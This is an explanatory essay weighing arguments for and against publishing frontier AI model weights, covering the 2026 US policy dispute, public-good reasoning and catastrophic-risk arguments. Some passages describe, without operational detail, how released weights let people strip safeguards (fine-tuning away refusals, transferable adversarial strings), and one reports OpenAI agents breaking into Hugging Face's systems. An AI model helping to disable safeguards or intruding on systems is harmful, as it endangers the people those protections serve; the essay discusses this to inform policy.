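# Open-weight release of frontier AI models: the duty to keep releasing, the shortage of independent developers, and long-run risk

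## What releasing a model's weights means, and why the decision reaches far into the future

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that make the model work. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them using a vast amount of text and other data until the model can produce language or code. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, likens them to dials whose settings hold much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes.

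Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, meaning within about a year of the most capable models, and fewer still publish the weights. OpenAI and Google offer some open-weight models but keep their strongest ones on private servers and sell access to them. Whether developers who publish weights should continue depends first on what others receive when they do.

Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model without an account and without the developer knowing. A hospital can use it on patient records that must not leave the building. A downloader can also fine-tune the model (train it further to change its behaviour) or compress it to fit a smaller machine, and then post the altered version for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the examples of adapting a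 model to a neglected minority language and to legal drafting. A downloader cannot read the weights as a programmer reads source code, because they are tables of numbers. People can therefore change a model's behaviour without being able to explain it.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses control of the model. Every request to a closed model, one that outsiders reach only through the developer's own app or interface, passes through the developer's computers. Staff can look for signs of abuse, shut an account, correct a fault for all users on the same day, or retire the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to these powers after a release. Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, produced it jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights. The developer can no longer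 watch how people use the model or trace a given misuse to its source. It can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It also cannot withdraw the model. Sites that host the files can delete them, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find a copy that someone else saved.

Releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harm. Some safeguards are filters and monitoring systems that run on the developer's servers, so they are not included in the released files. The model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests is included, but Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it.

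In mid-2026, a US Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. No such order could have removed Kimi K3 from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. The episode shows that governments can still govern closed models, and also that anyone who relies on those models can lose them overnight. Much of the dispute over open weights is about which of these two facts matters more.

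### From internal use to a fully open model

A model can be released to varying degrees. The table below condenses the scale that Bengio and colleagues use and adds a step for gated download, which Tse and colleagues discuss as an alternative to unrestricted release.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
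| Hosted interface | Use the model through an app, or send it requests from their own software; sometimes pay to fine-tune it | Who uses the model, in which version and with which filters | Midjourney v7, Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Gated download | Run and change the model on their own machines, if the developer approves them | Who receives the first copies | The first Llama (Meta, 2023) |
| Open weights | Run, change and pass on the model, within the licence | Licence terms, which only a court can enforce | Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 |
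| Fully open | Also study the training data and code, and try to repeat the training | Licence terms, if any | BLOOM (BigScience), with some limits on use |

A developer loses the most control at the gated download, when the files first leave its servers. In February 2023, Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. Restricting access this way works only as long as every approved person keeps the files private.

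Most developers who publish a model's weights keep back the training data and training code, although people often call any downloadable model "open source". For example, NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K3, lists the size and collection of the model's training data as undisclosed. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, calls this kind of release "open distribution" and argues that without the data nobody outside can properly test or reproduce the work. Releasing the data and code too changes what outsiders know more than what the developer controls. It hardly affects misuse, since a person who wants to misuse a model needs little besides the weights. It matters a good deal to anyone who hopes that openness will produce new developers, because an organisation cannot learn how to train the next model from the weights alone.

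### A decision that runs one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Tse and colleagues call releases "one-directional" and treat this as a defining feature of the problem. Developers often open models that were initially closed. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own services for the first eleven days, then published the weights. Meta did the same over a longer period with its Muse Spark series (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). A developer that regrets its openness can only decline to publish the next model, because the files it has already released stay in circulation.

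A developer can therefore reverse a decision to withhold a model, but not a decision to release one. If it withholds a model that turns out to be harmless, it can publish the model a few months later, and people lose whatever they would have done with it in the meantime. If somebody finds a way to do grave harm with a model that has already been published, the developer has no remedy left, and everyone else, from hosting sites to hospitals and security teams, has to limit the damage.

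This is a good argument for caution, but it applies to only one model's weights. If a rival publishes an equally capable model next month, the first developer's restraint will have delayed public access to that capability by only a month. The argument also assumes that the developer will still exist and still be willing to publish later. And waiting can itself have permanent effects if a few firms gain an irreversible lead while the weights stay private.

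### How far weights are a public good

The claim that developers have a duty to keep releasing model weights usually rests on the idea that open weights are a public good. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. A lighthouse beam is the textbook example. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good because it is hard to charge for something when nobody can be excluded.

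Weights have the first property completely, since a copy takes nothing from the original. They have the second in large part, because no technical barrier stops a downloader from using them, though a licence may restrict use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. The blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform in the business exceeds it. Z.AI set a much higher threshold for its model GLM-5.3. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026) reports that only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service must pass a security review. These terms bind large firms with a reputation and assets to lose, but they will not deter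 a criminal.

Running the model takes computing power, which has neither property. A chip busy with one person's request cannot serve another's, and its owner can turn anyone away. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) compares Kimi K3 to a restaurant's recipe that anyone may copy but that requires a kitchen almost nobody can afford. Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised AI chips, which the article prices at over 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) and which would draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load. Google Cloud describes a set-up with 16 newer chips, which is still far beyond a household or a small firm. The requirement varies with the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion parameters (another word for weights) that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory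 between them.

People without such equipment can rent the model from a company that runs it. Willison counted seven providers of Kimi K3 on release day, most of them charging the same as Moonshot. The file is therefore close to a public good, but these people still pay to use the model. They can choose among several competing sellers, whereas a closed model has one or a few.

The second property also means that nobody can shut out people who intend harm. Tse and colleagues point out that a release reaches amateurs, professional teams and well-funded organisations at once, and that these groups interact. For example, a skilled team can strip out the safeguards and repost the model, after which an amateur needs no skill to use it. The public-good argument therefore cannot settle the matter by itself, because its reasoning that the benefits of a release spread widely also applies to the harms.

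### Why the far future enters into it

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a central moral concern, or the central one, in decisions made today. If humanity survives for even a small fraction of the time that typical species do, people yet to be born will vastly outnumber those now alive, and longtermists see no reason why future lives should count for less. Longtermists largely accept the objection that nobody can foresee an action's effects centuries ahead and that most effects fade, so they look for the rare events whose effects would last.

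The clearest candidates are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not be an existential disaster if civilisation recovered, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one even if it killed no one. Writers on the subject use the term lock-in for a state like this, in which power or values become fixed for a very long time.

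The decision to release a model's weights could have lasting effects through what people do with the model while it is still powerful, or what they cannot do because they lack it. The files last forever, but a model from 2026 will be obsolete within a few years. There are two such dangers, and one is a reason to withhold the weights while the other is a reason to release them.

One danger is that giving everyone access to a dangerous capability could make a catastrophe possible. Biological weapons are the usual example. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Those safeguards are far easier to remove when the weights are open, and a single group with the will and the means could then cause a catastrophe. This evidence does not establish the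 much stronger claim that any model could raise the risk of human extinction.

The other danger is a lasting concentration of power. If a handful of companies or governments control the most capable AI, they decide who may use it and at what price. Landay adds that they also decide whose values the systems carry. Societies have dealt with markets with too few sellers before, but this concentration becomes a concern for the far future if AI grows so capable that whoever controls it no longer needs anyone else's cooperation and so can no longer be removed. Tse and colleagues list the diffusion of power among the four main benefits of open weights because it gives more people a say in how AI develops.

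Reducing either danger tends to worsen the other. Keeping weights private denies them to attackers, but also to the researchers, smaller states and competitors who might act as a check on the developer. Publishing the weights makes them available to all of these groups. This conflict leads people with the same concern for the future to opposite conclusions about release. Still, preventing one danger can sometimes help prevent the other, since a catastrophe could lead frightened governments to concentrate control over AI.

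### From GPT-2 to Muse Spark Open

Developers have changed their practice several times. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with about one two-thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3, but published only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It then released larger versions in steps, ending with the full model that November, in an early case of staged release. Meta's Llama made downloadable language models popular from 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which matched a then-leading OpenAI model on several tests. In April 2026 Meta kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*) and acknowledged on its Kimi site that the model trailed the best closed ones. That same month, more than 20 companies signed an open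 letter against early restrictions on open weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in late August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation. On 15 October Meta returned to publishing weights with Muse Spark Open, but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

People disagree about what developers should do next. Some think developers who can train near-frontier models owe it to the public to keep publishing the weights, because the public would otherwise depend on a few closed suppliers. Others think developers should withhold the weights of the most capable models, because nobody can take back a release that goes wrong. A third group rejects any general rule and wants developers to decide model by model, weighing how much each release would add to existing dangers against the good it would do.

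## The case for continuing to release

American technology companies made the best-known case for open weights in July 2026, when they feared their government would ban the Chinese models many of them had begun to use. They were writing to prevent a ban, which shaped what they argued and what they left out.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 appeared on Moonshot's own services in the middle of that month. It nearly matched American models at a much lower price. On 20 July Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), reported that parts of the Trump administration were again considering measures that would effectively ban such models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered letting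 American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped these plans, but some of them had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

In public the administration took a narrower line. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defended open models but condemned large-scale, covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The administration accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were an option.

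On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the browser maker Mozilla, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 signatories by 2 August. The longer list in Microsoft's copy of the letter includes Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he disputed some of the letter's claims about safety.

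The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the files and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they deny that a ban is the right response. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They write that any protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Because released weights cannot be recalled, this standard could mean acting only after the harm has become permanent.

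Washington did not impose a ban. In early August the White House settled on a voluntary review of advanced models that exempts open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Companies may submit closed models to the government before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release, but described the treatment of Chinese models as "far from resolved". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, went further in its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), writing that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

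Events so far support Krikorian's view. On the day of the letter, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some Chinese companies seemed certain to be added to the Entity List. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that by 18 November the administration had still taken no punitive action, although officials were discussing a rule requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose their use of Chinese models. Two days later, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative and recommended building one.

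The letter may not deserve the credit. In June, well before anyone signed it, the administration was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, as Malay Mail (2026) reported.

### A shared good that few companies have reason to supply

Markets undersupply open weights for the same reason they undersupply other public goods. A developer that sells access must charge more than the cost of running the model to recover the cost of training, so some people who would pay the running cost go without. A developer that publishes the weights serves those people too, but it gives up much of its income because any competitor can rent out the same model.

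Krikorian (2026) writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about four percent of the money, which fits this account. The first figure may not hold worldwide. Krikorian told the newsletter behind Artifacts' *Open it up* that roughly a third of the traffic through OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to many different models, goes to open models. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. Low revenue also partly reflects low prices, which are good for users. Still, we would expect a wide gap between use and income if developers of open models capture little of the value they create.

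Economists usually answer undersupply with public money, and the letter's requests for computing power and shared datasets are consistent with that approach. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, doubts that open-source software is a useful precedent. Volunteers can donate their labour to a software project, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a model, and Artzi asks where that money will come from. Artzi adds that if Chinese developers did rely on distillation, then open models are "largely hitchhiking" on spending by closed developers. Krikorian suggests that funding could come from governments, device makers such as Samsung, companies that give away a model to sell the infrastructure for running it, and closed laboratories that publish a model for everyday tasks and charge for a stronger one.

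### Scrutiny from outside

People who can use a model only through its developer's interface see only its inputs and outputs. With the weights, a researcher can examine the model's internal computations, train it further to reveal abilities hidden by its refusals, and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. The developer cannot replace the model during a study or cut off the researcher's access. Artzi calls open models a "lifeline for academic research" and acknowledges depending on them. The policy researcher Ben Brooks, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), adds that auditors and regulators can check an open model for concealed faults, such as a tendency to plant backdoors in code, before anyone relies on it.

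A developer could allow much of this research without publishing the model's weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi), favours giving selected researchers full access to a model's internals while keeping the weights private, and accepts that the weights might still leak. The developer would then choose who examines its model, which is a real drawback when their findings might embarrass it.

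The letter's signatories also argue that openness makes AI safer, because open-source software has shown that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity". The comparison is weaker than they suggest. When a programmer finds a flaw in Linux, others can read the faulty code, agree on a correction and send it to everyone who runs the software. A flaw in a model can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. Someone has to train the model further to remove it, and users don't have to install the new version. Developers had shared more than 160,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2025, according to Brooks, and each might need its own repair.

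A deeper difference is who wants the repair. The owner of a web server wants the corrected software because the flaw exposes them to attack, but a criminal who uses a model to write malicious code wants the uncorrected version and will keep it. Outside scrutiny can therefore do a lot to protect a model's users from its faults, but much less to protect other people from misuse. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) had already warned in *Open-Access AI* that open-weight models would not bring all the innovation and accountability that enthusiasts expected.

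The weights are also only part of what people use. Krikorian argues that open AI would let people check whether a chatbot works for them or for an advertiser. A reader of the *Artifacts* interview replied that sponsored recommendations almost always come from the instructions and search tools around the model, which developers do not publish with the weights. Krikorian similarly says elsewhere that one developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice line on the same model by surrounding it with different software.

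### Defenders who need what attackers have

The signatories argue that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, rehearse them and find weaknesses before attackers do. Closed models may refuse to help defenders when they need it most, because a victim's question about how an attack worked looks much like an attacker's.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because questions about it triggered the security filters on closed models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. A victim that depends on closed models can investigate only if its suppliers allow it, and in this case one of the leading suppliers had built the attacking agents.

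Krikorian disputes the claim that closed models are safer because the developer can cut off a user. That power comes from a contract, so it applies only to the developer's own customers, and a criminal can instead run one of the roughly two million open models on Hugging Face. This is a good reply to anyone who expects one company's restraint to keep AI models away from attackers. It works less well when the closed model is much more capable than anything available to download, because a criminal who cannot get it has to use a weaker one.

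The Hugging Face case is also a single incident, and closed developers could avoid a repeat by loosening the filters for vetted security teams. Defenders gain from an open model only if they can fix the flaws they find before attackers exploit them, and Amodei doubts that they generally can.

### A few points of failure and of control

When many organisations depend on the same closed model, a breach, an outage or a government order like the one that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline affects all of them at once. The signatories call such models "single points of failure". According to Hrant Kostanyan, who works for Reflection, one of the signatories, roughly 88% of American enterprises' use of models through their own software goes to three providers (*Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure*, World Economic Forum, 2026).

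A customer can guard against an outage by keeping accounts with two closed suppliers, but this does not help if both suppliers adopt the same rules or if one government controls them both. Only a copy of the model that they do not control helps in that case, so this argument is more about control than reliability. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers it the clearest argument for open models, saying that they prevent a mass concentration of power and that releasing them treats the technology as a public good.

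Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* bases its case on control, warning that people could end up renting AI from a provider that can change the terms at any time. As a precedent, it cites the web browser market, where Mozilla's free browser, Firefox, helped cut the share of Microsoft's Internet Explorer from 95% to 55% within a few years. Mozilla admits that closed AI is winning for now because it is easier to use, and its survey found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Publishing the weights gives customers an alternative, but many still lack the tools and staff to use it.

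Krikorian also sees a concentration risk in open models, because many of the best ones come from China. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open weights.

### Whether to stay behind the frontier

By August 2025 OpenAI and Meta seemed to have settled on the same compromise of publishing weaker models and keeping the strongest. OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in about five years, two days before the more capable GPT-5. Meta suggested it might withhold its most advanced models because of "novel safety concerns". Brooks's essay attacks this compromise.

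Brooks accepts that people can misuse an open model more easily than an equivalent closed one, but argues that a model's safeguards are only one barrier among several. Banks block suspicious payments, security companies patch software, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can control what they sell. Brooks considers the evidence that open models had made catastrophe more likely thin, but sees a clear harm in holding them back, because everyone would then depend on a few companies for capable AI, which the essay calls "digital feudalism". Brooks concludes that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of a risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce. If necessary, governments could require outside testing before release and a written account of the decision.

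The argument is weakest in its demand for confident evidence of danger. Brooks grants that the dangers of a frontier model may be unfamiliar, so confident evidence against releasing it is likely to arrive only after the release. Brooks also relies on a judgement that the best models of 2025 gave wrongdoers "only negligible advantages". In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it described as having unprecedented abilities for cyberattacks, and gave access to only a few partners.

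Some observers then argued that an open model with the same abilities as Mythos would be a disaster. Nathan Lambert replied within days in his newsletter, Interconnects, with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He pointed out that similar alarms had come and gone with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He also argued that a model of Mythos's size would be expensive to run, guessing that it would have about 8 trillion parameters and need roughly 100 specialised chips, at around $10,000 a day. A teenager with a laptop couldn't afford that, though a well-funded criminal group could. Lambert added that a country that imposed a general ban would lose its influence over the technology, because another country would build the best open models instead.

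Lambert considered the weakness of digital infrastructure far more tangible than the earlier fears, and thought hacking might prove to be a "red line" beyond which releasing weights becomes "morally grey". Lambert asked for better measurement of open models' hacking ability, and for targeted monitoring or even regulation if the models kept pace while defences stayed weak. In an early measurement in July, British and American government institutes jointly found Kimi K3 significantly below other frontier models in cyber ability.

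Brooks and Lambert both defend open weights, but they disagree about whether open models should trail closed ones. Lambert calls the delay of 6 to 18 months before an open model matches a closed one's abilities "a total blessing", because it gives people time to see what is coming. Brooks objects to a deliberate policy of keeping open models behind. Lambert's argument is a reason to want open models to continue, but also a reason to worry if the delay shrinks.

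The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticises governments and companies for responding to Mythos by spending heavily on restricting access and too little on hardening the systems that attackers would target. This is a strong argument for spending more on defence, but it gives a developer a reason to publish a dangerous model only if that spending follows.

### What the signatories stand to gain

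Many of the signatories profit from open weights. When models become cheap and plentiful, people buy more of what they need to run them, such as the chips Nvidia sells and the computers Microsoft rents out. Mowshowitz describes the letter as an attempt by such companies to make somebody else's product cheap while keeping their own proprietary. Artzi notes that Nvidia also benefits when its customers are too small and scattered to design their own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models.

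Opponents of open release also have interests at stake. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Krikorian says the loudest safety warnings came just as models became cheap. Artzi, who sees self-interest on every side, discloses working for both Google DeepMind and Cornell.

A company's endorsement of a conclusion is weaker evidence when the company stands to gain from it, though the conclusion may still be true. The number of signatures therefore matters little. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* sets Anthropic against almost all the rest of the industry, but companies that gain from the same policy will tend to agree about it. OpenAI and Google look like exceptions because they sell closed models, but Mowshowitz explains their support by saying they had nothing to lose by signing.

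### Permitted, good and owed

Signing the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model, and Meta signed while its newest model, Muse Spark, was still closed. The signatories mainly argue that governments should permit developers to release weights. They also argue that open weights are good for the country and deserve public support. They never claim that developers have a duty to release weights. People on both sides often treat these claims as one, although each needs a different kind of justification.

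Governments should permit release if a ban would do more harm than good. Krikorian argues that a ban would not stop criminals and would leave honest users unaware of what the models can do. If that is right, it is a reason not to ban even a model that its developer should never have published, just as the law permits many other unwise things because forbidding them would be worse.

Showing that a release is good requires comparing the good and harm people will do with that particular model with what would happen if the developer kept it. A good record for past models supports the next release only to the extent that the next model resembles them. Even if a release is good, it may be optional, since a company may deserve thanks for publishing a useful model even if keeping it would have wronged no one. Showing that developers have a duty to release requires explaining who could justly complain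 if they stopped, and why.

Sacks summed up the letter as asking only that open-source AI "should be allowed". Mowshowitz replies that "allowed" has come to mean subsidised and exempt from the controls on closed models. The letter does ask for public investment, so its signatories want more than permission. But subsidising open releases doesn't imply that developers have a duty to release their models, just as a government can pay farmers to plant trees without thinking they are obliged to.

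### What could ground a duty to release

A founding promise would be the simplest ground for a duty to keep releasing. A promise binds whoever made it, and only to its terms. OpenAI pledged to publish "strong" open models again, and Brooks counts GPT-OSS as keeping that pledge, although OpenAI had a better model. When Meta praised open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny", it was describing its interests and made no promise to anyone. Mozilla has a clearer commitment in its Manifesto, which has guided it for almost 20 years and includes decentralisation and open source among its principles, but Mozilla mostly builds tools and funds other people's projects. Even a plain promise to publish every model would not require releasing one that put strangers in serious danger, because they never agreed to bear that risk.

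Another argument for continuing to release is that users rely on the models. By August 2025, developers had shared 140,000 altered versions of Meta's Llama, and a company that encourages others to build on its models may owe them something when it changes course. But when a company stops publishing, its existing models keep working, because a release is permanent, which is also why a harmful one is so serious. Users lose the next model, which they hoped for but do not yet depend on. Their reliance might therefore oblige a developer to give fair warning that it will stop, and perhaps to keep repairing security faults for a time, but it does not oblige the developer to keep publishing new models indefinitely.

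Developers might also owe the public a debt, since they trained their models on what millions of people wrote. Publishing the weights would give something back to everyone, but it would not satisfy writers who wanted to be asked first or paid. Mozilla, which thinks that people who create data deserve a say in its use and a share of its value, is building a marketplace for licensed data. Every developer that used such data would owe this debt, including those whose models are too dangerous to publish.

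The most promising argument for a duty to keep releasing is that very few organisations can supply near-frontier weights. If a passenger falls ill on an aeroplane with one doctor aboard, the doctor has a duty to help that nobody else has. Such a duty exists only if the need is serious, the helper can reasonably bear the burden, nobody else will step in, and helping one person does not gravely endanger others.

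Each condition is open to doubt for model weights. Krikorian says that open models can handle about 80% of uses. If so, most users don't need the newest model. A hospital that must keep its records on its own machines and needs the best available diagnosis has a stronger claim than a company that wants a lower bill. Releasing weights may also cost the developer a lot, because income from one model pays for training the next. Moonshot, Z.AI and Meta all publish capable models, so no single one of them is in the doctor's position.

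A duty based on scarcity would therefore grow stronger as other suppliers dropped out, and would lapse for any model likely to do more harm than good. It might also fall on governments before companies, since a government can spread the cost over everyone who benefits. A Swiss public consortium has already trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

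## The case for withholding the most capable weights

People who want developers to withhold the most capable weights think that releasing some models already does more harm than good, or soon will. Most of them do not oppose open weights in general. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that openness has so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and object only to publishing models that could cause significant physical harm or disrupt key functions of society.

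### The argument in four premises

1. Some AI model will have a capability that allows a small group of people to cause a catastrophe.
2. A developer that publishes the model's weights gives that capability to everyone, including people who would use it in this way.
3. The developer cannot undo the release.
4. A catastrophe that ended or crippled civilisation would outweigh the ordinary gains from the release.

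If all four are true, developers should keep the weights of such a model private, at least until the world can protect itself against the capability.

Almost nobody disputes that a release is permanent. Ben Brooks and the economist Robin Hanson doubt that the evidence points to a catastrophic capability. Hanson also distrusts policies built around extreme and unlikely outcomes, so he doubts that a possible catastrophe should outweigh everything else. Nathan Lambert accepts that anyone can download the weights but notes that few people can afford to run a very large model.

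The argument must also assume that keeping the weights private makes the catastrophe less likely, an assumption missing from the list. Raffi Krikorian rejects this assumption, saying that criminals will simply use another model.

### Whether a catastrophic capability is coming

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Any bright science student could eventually have worked out the method, and among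 billions of people some would have used it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes or solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

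How dangerous a technology is depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, civilisation would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, one success would be enough to end it. An AI model could therefore be catastrophic even if it only gave such a team the help it needed to finish.

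Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question and claims only that nobody should be confident it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, poison, computer hacking or anything else. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but it is less effective against Bostrom, because a single invention could break with the trend.

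The evidence from AI models is also incomplete. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks. In April 2026 Anthropic still judged catastrophic risk to be low for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. But for known chemical and biological weapons, that judgement relied on safeguards such as filters that check requests. Someone who downloaded the weights could run the model without those filters. Anthropic's judgement is therefore good evidence about the risk of hosting the model, but much weaker evidence about the risk of releasing its weights.

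### What the weights give an attacker

Seger and colleagues describe several ways that access to a model's weights helps people get around its safeguards. Users could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning can undo refusals and also restore dangerous abilities that a developer had removed. A developer that offers fine-tuning only through its own interface can inspect the training examples first.

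A release can also weaken other developers' safeguards. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

The cost Lambert describes limits who could misuse a large model, but it does not exclude well-funded criminals. Seger and colleagues add that an attacker may need only a few answers from a model, since one critical flaw can be enough to disrupt a power grid or a bank.

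They also think a release matters less if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, which is the question of marginal risk.

### Setting a catastrophe against ordinary gains

The fourth premise is a claim about expected value. Suppose that withholding a model lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, that the catastrophe would do harm L, and that withholding costs people benefits G that they cannot get in another way. Withholding is then the better choice if

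Δp × L > G.

On Bostrom's definition, the smallest catastrophe that counts as devastation would kill about 1.2 billion people. Lowering its probability by one in a million would save about 1,200 lives on average. If the catastrophe also prevented future generations from existing, the loss L would be vastly larger, and a longtermist would give up large ordinary benefits to avoid a tiny risk.

This reasoning is fragile because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in probability. Keeping weights private might make a permanent tyranny more likely, and that harm would also be enormous. The size of the possible harm therefore supports withholding only if there is a separate reason to think withholding lowers the total risk.

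Bostrom's treatment of probability also implies that a restriction must be tight to achieve much. Suppose a new technology allows one person to kill at least a million people. Bostrom thinks it may be roughly as likely to allow that person to kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could then lie anywhere across about four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers covers only about 0.3 of one power of ten, so it would lower the risk by about 7%, within Bostrom's estimate of 5 to 10%. By the same arithmetic, keeping a model from half of would-be attackers would do little, while keeping it from 99% of them would halve the risk, because that covers two of the four powers of ten.

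### Openness now and openness later

Bostrom had already reached a cautious view through an argument that doesn't depend on malicious users. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he uses "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He finds almost any increase in openness desirable in the short run, because it spreads useful techniques at little cost.

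Bostrom's long-run concern is that very advanced AI would raise two problems. The control problem is how to design systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls such systems uses them for the common good. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. Suppose a system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to fall behind or skip the work. The same pressure applies if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

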